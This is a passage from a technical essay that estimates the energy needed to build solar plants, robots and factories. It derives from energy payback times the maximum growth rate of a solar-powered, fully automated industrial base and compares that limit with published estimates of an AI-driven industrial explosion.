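| Cement, 71% clinker | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.2 | none |
| Concrete | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 | none |
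| Polysilicon | 300 | 67 | 73, plus carbon | 32 | none |
| Solar wafers | 600 | 144 | 153, plus carbon | 32 | none |

The all-electric column assumes electric furnaces for pellets and slabs, inert anodes for aluminum, battery trucks in copper mines, and an electric cement kiln that uses 3.3 GJ per tonne of clinker. No one yet runs inert anodes or an electric clinker kiln at commercial scale, so the aluminum and cement entries are targets. The silicon minimum is the energy needed to split silica into silicon and oxygen.

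### The parts of a one-megawatt solar plant

Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems*, a study from the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory, list everything that goes into a large American solar farm. Its panels turn with the sun on steel trackers. Each panel has an area of 1.99 square meters and a rated output of 405 watts, so one megawatt needs

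1,000,000 / 405 × 1.99 = 4,914 square meters of panel

The study gives the amounts of most materials per square meter. The trackers, for example, use 9.5 kg of steel per square meter, or 47 tonnes for the plant. Fences, inverters (which turn the panels' direct current into alternating current) and transformers bring the total steel to 53 tonnes. The whole plant weighs about 120 tonnes.

The next table multiplies these masses by the energy figures above. The energy figures for glass, plastics and metal shaping are estimates from typical values. Glass takes 8 GJ per tonne, including soda ash and tempering, and plastic takes 80 GJ per tonne, about half of which is the oil and gas that becomes the plastic itself. The silicon row adds the energy for pulling crystals and sawing wafers to the figure for polysilicon. The transport figure comes from the study and is mostly fuel for container ships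 from Asia.

| Item | Tonnes | Fuel, GJ | Electricity, MWh | Total, GJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 53 | 840 | 16 | 900 |
| Aluminum | 9.8 | 345 | 141 | 850 |
| Polysilicon, made into wafers | 2.8 | 160 | 257 | 1,090 |
| Copper | 2.3 | 45 | 15 | 100 |
| Glass | 39 | 270 | 12 | 310 |
| Plastics and transformer oil | 12.7 | 830 | 8 | 860 |
| Concrete | 1.5 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Shaping metal and remelting trimmings | | 110 | 25 | 200 |
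| Cell and panel factories | | | 53 | 190 |
| Transport and installation | | 180 | | 180 |
| Total | | 2,780 | 527 | 4,680 |

The plant therefore takes about 4,700 GJ, or 1,300 MWh, of delivered energy per megawatt. Silicon accounts for about 2% of the mass but 23% of the energy, while steel accounts for 44% of the mass and 19% of the energy. Concrete adds little because installers usually drive steel posts straight into the ground and use concrete foundations only on difficult terrain.

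Scrap adds little to this sum because mills and factories remelt their trimmings. If a tenth of the metal ends up as trimmings, recycling them takes about 30 GJ, while replacing them with new metal from ore would take 200 GJ.

Two entries in the published list look wrong. The list gives the weight of the transformer for a 2.7 MW inverter as 53 tonnes, including 21 tonnes of oil, but transformers of that rating usually weigh less than 10 tonnes. It also includes only enough inverters for 0.57 MW of alternating current per megawatt of panels, while the study's stated ratio requires 0.75 MW. Correcting both would lower the total by about 6%.

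The panels in the study are also older than those on sale now. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2025) gives an average efficiency of 22.0% for silicon panels in late 2024, compared with 20.3% in the American study, and 2,100 kg of polysilicon per megawatt instead of 2,800. More efficient panels need less glass, frame and tracker for the same output. With both changes, the total falls to about 4,200 GJ.

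Switching to the all-electric processes barely changes the total energy the plant takes, but electricity use rises from 527 to about 940 MWh. Another 320 MWh is still fuel or raw material for plastics, oil, silicon furnaces and ships. Making the plastics from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide would take more energy than making them from oil.

### Comparing the sum with published results

Smith and colleagues calculate primary energy, and their total for building the plant is 11,900 GJ per megawatt with panels from average Asian factories. To compare, the 527 MWh of electricity in the table has to be converted at the study's American average of 35.24% for grid efficiency, which is 10.2 GJ per MWh:

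2,780 + 527 × 10.2 = 8,200 GJ

This is about 3,700 GJ lower than the published figure. Half of the gap comes from silicon, for which the study has 4,700 GJ and the table's entries give 2,800 GJ. The study assumes 72 kWh of electricity per kilogram of polysilicon and 38.4 kWh per kilogram of ingot, while the Chinese averages for 2024 were 54.5 and 22.3 kWh. The study also counts items that the sum leaves out, such as process gases, silver paste, packaging, and freight between factories. For cables, where the two calculations cover nearly the same materials, they agree within a few percent.

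The primary total also depends on where the factories buy their electricity. The same plant takes 10,200 GJ if the silicon comes from southwestern China, which has a lot of hydropower, and 13,200 GJ if it comes from the northeast, which relies more on coal. The delivered energy would be nearly the same.

Most studies report an energy payback time, which is the energy needed to build the system divided by the fuel that power stations would have burned each year to make the same electricity. Smith and colleagues also count maintenance and dismantling, and they subtract a credit for the recovered metal. The payback times in the table are for panels with average imports in Kansas, low-carbon imports in Arizona and high-carbon imports in Washington State.

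| Location | Output in the first full year, MWh per MW | Payback time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Arizona | 2,070 | 0.5 |
| Fredonia, Kansas | 1,700 | 0.6 |
| Seattle, Washington | 1,250 | 1.2 |

European studies usually give longer times. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022), a fact sheet from the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, gives 1.2 years for single-crystal silicon panels on a European roof and 0.9 years for thin-film cadmium telluride panels, which contain no silicon wafers. For systems made in Europe, Fraunhofer ISE gives 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. The 2026 edition of the institute's *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on location.

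Most of the difference from Kansas is sunlight. A later fact sheet in the same series, Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, assumes that a fixed roof system yields 975 kWh per kilowatt a year, compared with 1,700 kWh for trackers in Kansas. If the 2022 fact sheet used the same yield and a grid efficiency of 35%, its payback time implies an energy total of

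1.2 × 975 × 3.6 / 0.35 = 12,000 MJ per kilowatt

That is 12,000 GJ per megawatt, almost the same as the American total, even though a roof needs no trackers. The programme's panel data were probably older, since its inventories dated from 2020. It published new ones in 2026, and pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) reports that they draw on 83 factory assessments. Ingot makers now reuse more of their own silicon offcuts. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability* reports that the new inventories cover TOPCon cells, so studies that adopt them will probably report shorter payback times.

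For a society that runs on solar power, the delivered energy used to build a plant should be compared with the electricity the plant produces. The plant in the table takes 1,300 MWh to build and produces 1,700 MWh a year in Kansas, so its energy payback time is 0.76 years, or about nine months. This is the payback time that limits how fast a solar-powered industrial base can grow.

### Cars, robots and factory buildings

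A car contains many of the same materials but takes much more work to make. A typical car of 1.4 tonnes has about 900 kg of steel and iron, 180 kg of aluminum, 25 kg of copper, 250 kg of plastics and rubber, and 40 kg of glass. At the rates above, these take

15 + 16 + 1 + 20 + 0.3 = 52 GJ

Casting, stamping and machining the parts take roughly 15 GJ more, and painting and assembly take about 10 GJ, much of it to heat and clean the air in the paint shop. These figures exclude the battery in an electric car. The materials figure is for new metal, although many aluminum castings are made from scrap.

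Making the materials for a 500 kg industrial robot takes about 16 GJ if it contains 350 kg of iron and steel, 80 kg of aluminum, 30 kg of copper and some plastic. Foundries melt the iron and aluminum again to cast the arms, which takes about 4 GJ. Machining, hardening and grinding the gears and bearings might take 9 GJ, since machine tools use most of their power for pumps, coolant and idling. Motors and electronics add about 5 GJ, and painting, assembly and testing add 3 GJ. Fabrication therefore takes about 21 GJ, more than the materials. Factories rarely publish such data, so the true figure for fabrication could easily be half or double that.

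Most of the energy needed to construct a building goes into making its materials. A steel-framed factory hall of 10,000 square meters might contain 800 tonnes of steel, 7,200 tonnes of concrete, and 50 tonnes of insulation and roofing. Making the steel takes 13,600 GJ, the concrete 3,100 GJ, and the rest about 2,500 GJ. Cutting and welding the frame, hauling the materials and running the site machinery add perhaps 3,600 GJ.

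| Object | Materials, GJ | Fabrication, GJ | Fabrication's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar plant, 1 MW | 4,110 | 390 | 9% |
| Factory hall, 10,000 square meters | 19,000 | 3,600 | 16% |
| Car | 52 | 25 | 32% |
| Industrial robot | 16 | 21 | 57% |
| Processed chip wafer, 300 mm | 0.2 | 5.4 | 96% |

Fabrication takes a larger share of the total energy when parts must be more precise and when each kilogram goes through more steps. Counting only the energy needed to make the steel, aluminum and copper therefore gives a fair estimate for buildings and power plants, but underestimates the total for robots and computers by a lot.

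The machines inside a factory can also take more energy to make than the building. At 100 kg of machinery per square meter, the hall would hold 1,000 tonnes. If the machines take as much energy per tonne as the robot (74 GJ), they add 74,000 GJ, more than three times as much as the hall.

### Duplicating the world's stock

Researchers estimate how much steel is in use by adding up past production and subtracting what has probably worn out. According to worldsteel, the world's annual output of crude steel was 189 million tonnes in 1950 and passed 1,800 million in 2018. Output over the 30 years to 2025 adds up to about 42 billion tonnes. If products last an average of 30 years and 80% of crude steel ends up in them, the world has about 34 billion tonnes in use. An average life of 25 years would give 31 billion tonnes, and 40 years would give 40 billion.

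The same method gives roughly 1.1 billion tonnes of aluminum, 0.5 billion of copper and 600 billion of concrete. The concrete estimate is the least certain, because some cement goes into mortar and plaster and nobody tracks demolition closely.

| Material | In use, billion tonnes | Energy to duplicate, exajoules | All-electric, thousand TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 34 | 580 | 163 |
| Aluminum | 1.1 | 96 | 24 |
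| Copper | 0.5 | 21 | 5 |
| Concrete | 600 | 260 | 72 |
| Total | | 957 | 264 |

The world uses roughly 400 to 450 exajoules of delivered energy a year, so duplicating these four stocks would take a little more than two years of that supply. If industry could use only a tenth of it, the job would take more than twenty years. Making the same materials in all-electric plants would take almost nine years of the world's electricity supply at today's rate.

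Steel accounts for 60% of the energy. At their 2025 output, steelmakers would need 23 years to duplicate the steel in use, and doing it sooner would require more steelmaking capacity. Copper takes little energy, but duplicating the copper in use would consume about half of known reserves.

The total leaves out bricks, asphalt, gravel under roads, glass, plastics and all fabrication. But a new industrial base would not need to copy everything, because much of the steel and concrete in use is in homes, offices and roads that an automated factory could do without.

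### Common mistakes

Adding these figures together can count the same energy twice. Copper's 42 GJ already includes mining and grinding, and the wafer figure already includes the polysilicon. Reinforcing bars are part of the steel stock, so the concrete rate here excludes them. Recycling credits can cause a similar error. Smith and colleagues subtract 1,000 GJ per megawatt, or 8% of the total, for metal that recyclers will recover from the plant after 30 years. An industrial base that doubles within a few years cannot use that metal in time.

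The plant's energy payback time is about 0.6 years if the energy invested and the yearly output are both converted to primary energy, or 0.76 years if both are counted as delivered energy. Either figure is valid. Dividing the study's 11,900 GJ of primary energy by the plant's yearly electricity output of 1,700 MWh (6,120 GJ) gives 1.9 years, which is wrong because it mixes the two conventions.

Panels account for 8,800 of the 11,900 GJ in the study, so a figure for panels alone misses a quarter of the energy. Trackers take 1,700 GJ, inverters and transformers 780, and cables and fences 380. The study also leaves out batteries. Storing half of an average day's output for the night would take 2.3 MWh of batteries in Kansas. At roughly 0.5 GJ per kWh, they would add about 1,200 GJ of delivered energy, a quarter of the plant's total delivered energy. Long power lines would add more.

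Developers may state a solar farm's capacity as the direct-current power of its panels or the alternating-current power of its inverters. In the American design, a farm rated at 1 MW of alternating current has 1.34 MW of panels. Using a bill of materials for 1 MW of panels would understate the energy needed to make the farm's materials by a quarter.

Copying figures from old inventories can carry errors into a new total. Smith and colleagues found that one widely used 2021 inventory had apparently swapped the silicon inputs for ingots and wafers, and that its figure for the heat used in cell making was about a hundred times that in two other inventories. An older inventory for trackers listed twice as much steel and aluminum as the one they chose. Because trackers contain most of the plant's steel, using the older inventory would add about 900 GJ per megawatt.

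## From energy payback to a maximum growth rate

The Kansas solar plant described earlier has an energy payback time of about nine months, or nearly a year with enough batteries to store half a day's output. This time sets the maximum rate at which such plants could multiply if energy were the only thing in short supply. Real growth would be slower if ore, machines or skilled labor ran short first.

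### The formula

Let P be the yearly electricity output of all the plants, T the payback time in years, and f the share of output that goes into building more plants. By the definition of payback time, adding 1 MWh of yearly output takes T MWh. Builders spend f × P each year, so output rises at the rate

dP/dt = (f / T) × P

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Here the growth rate is g = f / T, and the doubling time is 0.69 / g, or 0.69 × T / f. For T = 1 year:

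f = 1: g = 1 / 1 = 1.0 a year, doubling in 0.69 years (8 months)

f = 0.5: g = 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 a year, doubling in 1.4 years (17 months)

These are continuous rates. Output that grows at a continuous rate of 1.0 is 2.72 times as large after a year, which would appear in national statistics as growth of 172%. A rate of 0.5 corresponds to growth of 65%.

With f = 1, every MWh goes into building new power plants, and none is left for homes, computers, or trucks that carry anything else. Even f = 0.5 is far higher than in any country today.

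### Replacing worn-out plants

If plants last L years, the ones retiring today are those that builders added L years ago, when they were adding fewer. When additions grow at the rate g, retirements equal a fraction e^(−gL) of additions. Only the remainder increases output, so

g = (f / T) × (1 − e^(−gL))

Because g appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial. For T = 1 and f = 1:

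| Plant life, years | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 |

Wear has little effect on the maximum growth rate unless a plant's life is close to its payback time. It matters more when growth is slow. A fleet that isn't growing must still use T / L of its output to replace worn-out plants, where T is the payback time and L is the plant's life. That is 3.3% for a one-year payback time and a 30-year life.

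A fast-growing industry would therefore benefit from building lighter, less durable plants. A design that takes half the energy to build but lasts only two years has a maximum growth rate of 1.96 a year, almost double that of the 30-year plant.

Mirletz (2024) finds the opposite for a slower expansion, with longer panel life improving all six measures studied. Its scenarios reach up to 75 TW of solar panels by 2050, which means growth of about 13% a year from today's roughly 3 TW. At that pace, 14% of new panels would replace old ones if panels lasted 15 years, but only 2% if they lasted 30.

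### Construction lag

Builders spend energy on a plant before it generates any. If the gap is d years, today's additions depend on what the fleet could spare d years ago, when it was smaller. The formula becomes

g = (f / T) × e^(−gd)

With T = 1 year, f = 1 and a lag of half a year, substituting g = 0.7 into the right-hand side gives e^(−0.35) = 0.70, so the lag reduces growth from 1.0 to about 0.7 a year. The next table also shows a much lighter plant that repays its energy in a tenth of a year.

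| Lag, years | Growth rate, T = 1 | Doubling time | Growth rate, T = 0.1 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8 months | 10 | 25 days |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 10 months | 3.8 | 66 days |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 months | 2.7 | 95 days |
| 1 | 0.57 | 15 months | 1.7 | 145 days |

With a half-year lag, cutting the payback time tenfold raises growth less than fourfold. Once the payback time is down to weeks, faster shipping and assembly raise growth more than lighter panels do.

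The lag in the formula is the average time between spending the energy and switching the plant on, which is shorter than the time the whole supply chain takes. Silicon wafers account for 23% of the energy that went into the Kansas plant. If factories made the wafers nine months before the plant started and all the other energy went in three months before, the average lag would be 4.4 months.

Using the average lag slightly overstates the maximum growth rate, because energy spent early lowers the rate more than energy spent late raises it. If half the energy is spent a year ahead and half on the last day, the average lag is still half a year, but the maximum growth rate is 0.68 instead of 0.70.

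### The energy in factories

The payback times so far include the energy that factories use, but not the energy it took to build the factories. Let b be the time a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it.

Heavy process plants have a short b. A 500,000-ampere aluminum cell draws 2.05 MW, or 177 GJ a day. If its steel shell, carbon lining and conductors took 4,000 GJ to make, b is 23 days. Precision manufacturing has a longer b. The 10,000-square-meter hall described earlier, with its 1,000 tonnes of machinery, embodies about 97,000 GJ. If it made 10,000 robots a year and used 21 GJ to fabricate each one, b would be 97,000 / 210,000 years, or five and a half months.

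Adding g × P of new output each year takes g × P × T of energy directly. The factories that do this work embody b times that amount, and they must multiply at the rate g as well, which takes a further g × b × (g × P × T) each year. Setting the total equal to f × P gives

g = f / (T × (1 + g × b))

With T = 1, f = 1 and b = 0.25, growth is 0.83 a year.

Young factories add more energy to each product because the energy used to build them has been spread over fewer products. In an economy that isn't growing, a factory with b = 0.25 that runs for 20 years adds 0.25 / 20, or about 1%, to the energy of everything it makes. At a growth rate of 0.83 per year, half of all factories are less than ten months old, and factories add 0.83 × 0.25, or 21%.

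The next table combines the corrections for T = 1. It assumes that the energy to build factories is used half a year before they open, and so a full year before the plants they help build start up. Replacing old plants makes no visible difference if plants last 30 years.

| Corrections included | f = 1 | Doubling time | f = 0.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months | 0.50 | 17 months |
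| Half-year lag | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.41 | 20 months |
| Lag and factories (b = 0.25) | 0.61 | 14 months | 0.37 | 22 months |

### Why fast growth runs out of scrap

Growth limits recycling because scrap comes from metal made years earlier, when output was smaller. If products last L years and metal use grows at the rate g, today's scrap is at most the metal produced L years ago. Recycled metal can therefore supply at most about e^(−gL) of current use, which is also the share of output that replaces worn-out products.

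With yearly doubling and ten-year lives, g is 0.69 and the share is

e^(−0.69 × 10) = 0.001, or 0.1%

| Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Limit, 10-year life | Limit, 30-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 0.03 | 74% | 41% |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 0.1% | practically zero |

The first row is close to steel's recent history. Mills made about 750 million tonnes of steel in 1995 and 1,849 million in 2025, so even recycling all the 30-year-old steel without loss would have supplied only 41% of the 2025 output.

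The limit is approximate because products have different lifespans. If half the metal came back after 5 years and half after 15, the average life would still be 10 years, but the limit under yearly doubling would be 1.6%. Metal from deliberately short-lived panels would come back even sooner. Factory trimmings don't raise the limit, because they were part of the same year's output.

An expanding industry could also get materials by recycling what already exists. The steel now in buildings, bridges, cars and other products equals 18 years of today's output, but if annual steel use doubled every year, recycling all of that steel would meet demand for less than four years.

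Energy estimates for a fast-growing industrial base should therefore use the figures for metal made from ore. The Kansas plant's 4,700 GJ per megawatt is already based on them. With recycled steel, aluminum and copper, the plant would take about 3,100 GJ per megawatt and its payback time would fall from 0.76 to about 0.5 years, but only a slow-growing industry can make that saving.

### Nuclear programmes and solar breeders

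Energy analysts in Britain worked on this problem in the mid-1970s, when governments were planning to build nuclear power stations quickly. Peter Chapman of the Open University and John Price, writing for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, pointed out that reactors use energy for years before they deliver any. A programme that built them fast enough could therefore use more energy than it generated.

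Suppose a reactor repays its energy in one year and builders spend that energy three years before start-up, on average. The share of output that the programme consumes is f = g × T × e^(3g). If the number of reactors doubles every two years,

f = 0.35 × 1 × e^1.04 = 0.98

and nearly all the electricity goes back into building reactors. If it doubles every five years, f is only 0.21. The critics' argument was thus about the pace of construction, and did not show that an individual reactor was a poor source of energy.

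Solar engineers asked whether a panel factory could run on its own panels, which they called a solar breeder. Solarex built a factory based on this idea in Frederick, Maryland, in the early 1980s. *Can we ‘afford’ storage?* (Dale, Barnhart and Benson, 2013) credits the formula g = f / T to a 1981 paper by D. P. Grimmer. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) reports that Grimmer argued solar technologies should have short payback times and long lives.

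### When the solar industry outgrew its payback time

The formula also gives f from the growth rate and the payback time. When f is above 1, the industry uses more energy than its products generate, and other power stations supply the difference.

Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University did this calculation for solar power in 2013. They found that the industry had been using more energy than it produced since 2000, with use exceeding output by 75% around 2008. It probably became a net producer in 2012, and they expected its total output since 2000 to catch up with its total energy use between 2015 and 2020 (Golden 2013, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*).

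Falling energy use per panel explains most of this turnaround. In *Can we afford storage?*, a follow-up by the same group, Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014) report that the electricity needed per watt of panels fell by 13 to 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. At 60% growth a year, capacity doubles every 18 months, so the payback time falls by 9 to 14% a year. At that rate, f takes four to six years to fall from 1.75 to 1, roughly matching the interval from 2008 to 2012.

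Dale and Benson projected that solar panels would supply about 10% of the world's electricity in 2020 if growth continued at the same rate. At the 2013 payback time, making new panels would consume about 9% of the world's electricity, leaving almost none of the panels' output for other users. If the payback time kept falling, it would consume less than 2%. Growth slowed, and solar power supplied only about 3% in 2020.

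Other studies also find a deficit but differ on when it ended. *Net CO2 emissions from global photovoltaic development* (2014) puts net energy consumption over 19 years at about 286 petajoules (million GJ), during which capacity grew by almost 40% a year to 64 GW. At 1 kWh a year per watt, the average that Carbajales-Dale and colleagues use, 64 GW generates 230 petajoules a year and could have made up the deficit in about 15 months if construction had stopped.

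Louwen and colleagues used 40 life-cycle studies from 1976 to 2014 and found that energy payback times had fallen from about 5 years in 1992 to about 1 year. In their more realistic scenario, the solar industry's total energy output exceeded its total energy use before 2012. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend, they put the date between 1997 and 2015, or between 2009 and 2018 if panels performed poorly. Dale and Benson's date is later partly because they counted electricity instead of primary energy and used only studies from 1990 to 2010.

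Louwen and colleagues also criticize an earlier estimate that limited sustainable growth for single-crystal panels to about 7% a year. That limit implies a payback time of 14 years and assumes no improvement. They add that an industry can grow faster than 1 / T for a while and make up the energy deficit later, as solar power did.

An industrial base can use outside energy in the same way, but only for a short time. Suppose a solar fleet with T = 1 puts all its output into growth and also receives a constant outside supply ten times its initial output. Its output grows by a factor of 20 in the first year, 3.6 in the second and 3.0 in the third, which is close to the yearly factor of 2.7 possible without outside energy. The outside supply makes the fleet large sooner but doesn't raise its maximum long-run growth rate.

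Carbajales-Dale and colleagues also counted storage, and put the energy needed to make batteries at 0.153 kWh per Wh. Backing up a watt of panels for 24 hours takes about 2.4 Wh, because an average panel delivers only 11.5% of its rated output, so the batteries take

2.4 × 0.153 = 0.37 kWh

This adds 0.37 years to the payback time, which raises f by 22 percentage points at 60% growth. In 2012, some kinds of panel were already using more energy than they returned and could not support any storage. The most common kind, multi-crystalline silicon, could support 1.3 days of battery storage, or 6.5 days of storage using pumped water or compressed air.

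Wind turbines had far more room to grow. Offshore wind was growing at 33% a year and using only 10 to 20% of its output for growth. Adding three days of battery storage would raise the energy needed for each watt of turbines to 2.9 kWh. Each watt produces 2.2 kWh a year, so the payback time would be 1.3 years and the fraction of output used for growth would be f = 0.33 × 1.3 = 0.43. The industry would still deliver more than half of its electricity to other users.

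### The energy return that growth requires

Economists and energy analysts often express the same limit in terms of energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy needed to obtain it. Some analysts fear a "net energy cliff", where supplying energy takes so much energy that too little is left for everything else. Estimates of the minimum return a society needs range from just above 1 to 15.

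EROI usually covers a plant's whole life, so it doesn't determine how fast plants can multiply. For example, *Comparing the net-energy balance of standalone photovoltaic-coupled electrolysis and photoelectrochemical hydrogen production* calculates that a solar plant with an energy payback time of 1.1 years returns, over 20 years, 14.9 times the energy invested in it. Ignoring upkeep, a plant that repays its energy in 1 year and lasts 30 years has an EROI of 30, and so does one that repays its energy in 0.1 years and lasts 3 years, but plants of the second kind can multiply almost ten times as fast.

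Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, an economic model of growth under different energy sources, uses a measure that does include time. It adds the yearly rise in energy supply to the energy invested in new supply, and divides by the energy invested. In the notation used here, and ignoring wear,

EROI = (f × P + g × P) / (f × P) = 1 + g / f = 1 + 1 / T

Lemoine proves that an economy producing anything besides energy must have an EROI greater than 1 + g. EROI on this measure is 1 + 1/T, so the condition is equivalent to the growth ceiling, g < 1/T. Keeping energy per person constant while the population grows by 1% a year requires only an EROI above 1.01, and solar plants with a one-year payback have an EROI of about 2.

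A high enough return does not guarantee growth, though, because making panels also takes labor and machines. In Lemoine's model, if energy cannot easily replace them, output per person stays constant without new technology, or shrinks if the panels are not productive enough. Solar power drives growth by itself only if energy can substitute for labor and machines and each panel returns enough energy. Energy per person then grows at

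1 / T − (ρ + λ)

where λ is the share of panels that wears out each year and ρ measures people's impatience, the rate at which they discount the future.

The model's result depends on more saving than any real society would accept. With T = 1, ρ = 3% and population growth of 1%, its best path puts 98% of all energy into making panels, because the people in the model are patient and the returns are very high. Putting a smaller share f into panels reduces growth in proportion.

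Energy also grows much faster than output in the model, because other goods still need labor. If energy's weight in production were 0.05 and labor's 0.65, output per person would grow at a fourteenth of the rate of energy per person (0.05 / 0.70). In Lemoine's simulation of solar-driven growth, output per person grows only 0.2 to 0.3% a year.

In another version of the model, robots and energy make both the panels and more robots. This removes labor from energy production, and growth no longer requires that energy can easily replace other inputs. But the robots must multiply as fast as the panels, so faster growth diverts more energy into building robots and leaves less for panels. Young factories impose the same penalty in the formula above.

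Lemoine warns against judging an economy by its EROI alone. In the simulations, EROI can stay above the minimum while output per person shrinks, and it can fall toward the minimum while energy keeps becoming more abundant. The December 2025 version of the paper has no finished numerical results for its combined model of coal, gas and solar power, so it doesn't show which of these paths the real economy is on.

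## Published estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow

Energy payback would let an industry powered by today's solar panels double in about 14 months at best, allowing for construction lags and the energy needed to build factories. Real industry grows far more slowly, mainly because every new factory needs workers. Several researchers have estimated how fast factories could multiply if machines did all the work, including making more machines. They assume AI that can do any job a person can, and they count physical output, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of robots, instead of GDP.

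### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, is a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It gives a rough estimate that robots able to build more robots without human help could double in number in about a year with today's technology. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate in two ways.

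One method divides the value of factories by the value they add each year. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines (the note has billions, evidently by mistake), so factories take 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years to produce their own value. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time and expect better management by AI to shorten it by a factor of two to four. But new factories start producing before the 2.1 years are up, so by the payback formula the stock would double in 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.4 years even without that improvement.

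The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes robot makers spread the cost of their factories over about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to pay for themselves ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers. They put less weight on this method.

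The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, smelters and power stations that supply the factories, and these would have to multiply too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised the most important case, objecting that the note overlooked the minimum doubling time set by the energy payback time of solar panels, around a year in published studies. Another commenter replied that this figure applies to today's panels and is not a physical limit, since duckweed, a floating plant that also grows on sunlight, can double in a few days.

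Both are right. Today's payback time permits yearly doubling only if nearly all the electricity goes into growth. The objection matters more for the faster growth Davidson and Hadshar expect later. They think the number of robots will double one to five times before robots become twice as easy to make, and that this improvement would double the growth rate. They also think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Panels have improved more slowly than the fast end of that range, since at the learning rate given earlier, halving the electricity needed per watt takes three to five doublings of cumulative production.

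*The Industrial Explosion* bases its limit of days or weeks per doubling on animals. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. A reader asked in the comments why engineers could not do better than evolution. The reply was that the figure is indeed not really an upper bound, but that it could also be too fast, because flies may lack the abilities needed to rebuild an economy.

### What every industry buys from every other

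Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power stations in his 2026 series of four posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He combines the U.S. government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs.

A single industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of other goods, wears out 5 cents' worth of equipment, and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment and buildings. The remaining 45 cents can go into new capacity, so output grows at

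0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 a year

Binder does this for 398 industries at once, using a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix that grows fastest when it reinvests everything. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the current American economy, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%.

The next table adds costs one at a time. The first two result columns assume that factories run around the clock except for normal maintenance stops, and the last two assume that they never stop.

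| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate, no stops | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment only | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Mining and fuel that need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Lags of 6 months for buildings, 1 for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 | 9 months |
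| About half of output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 | 15 months |

Replacing workers costs little in this model because a $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. One reader thought advanced chip factories would be the real bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder answered that they make up a small part of the capital, so builders could start more of them early. He had not studied chips in detail, however.

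Most of these rates depend on fossil fuels. Oil would run out first, because building a second copy of today's capital stock while running the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels. An economy running on solar power with four hours of batteries, at the prices projected for 2030, would grow at a rate of 0.45 a year before accounting for lags. The true figure is probably lower, because four hours of storage doesn't last through the night.

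### Methods that need less equipment

Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder drops the assumption that factories keep using current methods. Automated factories don't need offices, canteens or payroll departments, and leaving these out raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year if construction lags are short. Better management, cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and methods that use more labor and less equipment could raise it to about 1.3.

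Binder also lets each industry choose among American production methods from 1947 to 2017. Older factories used more workers and fewer machines, which suits an economy where labor is nearly free. With this choice, growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year at the upper end. His central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months. He is less confident in the gain from older methods for goods that have changed since 1947.

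Older methods would help much less in a solar economy. Steelmakers in the 1960s used more than twice as much energy per tonne as they do today, so a mill built the old way would need less machinery but far more power plants. Current solar panels could not support even the upper half of Binder's range, because a growth rate of 2 a year requires an energy payback time under six months, which is shorter than the Kansas plant's.

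An engineer who commented on the post expects a doubling time of about five weeks, mainly because machines a fifth of the normal size could run through most processes five times as fast. By the payback formula, the power supply would then have to repay its energy in less than

5 / 0.69 = 7 weeks

Small machines don't reduce the energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminum. The five-week figure therefore depends on much lighter solar panels.

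### Power generation as the tightest sector

The fourth part of Binder's series calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long the industry would have to run to make the amount of its own product needed, directly or through suppliers, to duplicate it. The calculation again assumes round-the-clock work and leaves out lags. The last row gives the growth rate of the whole economy.

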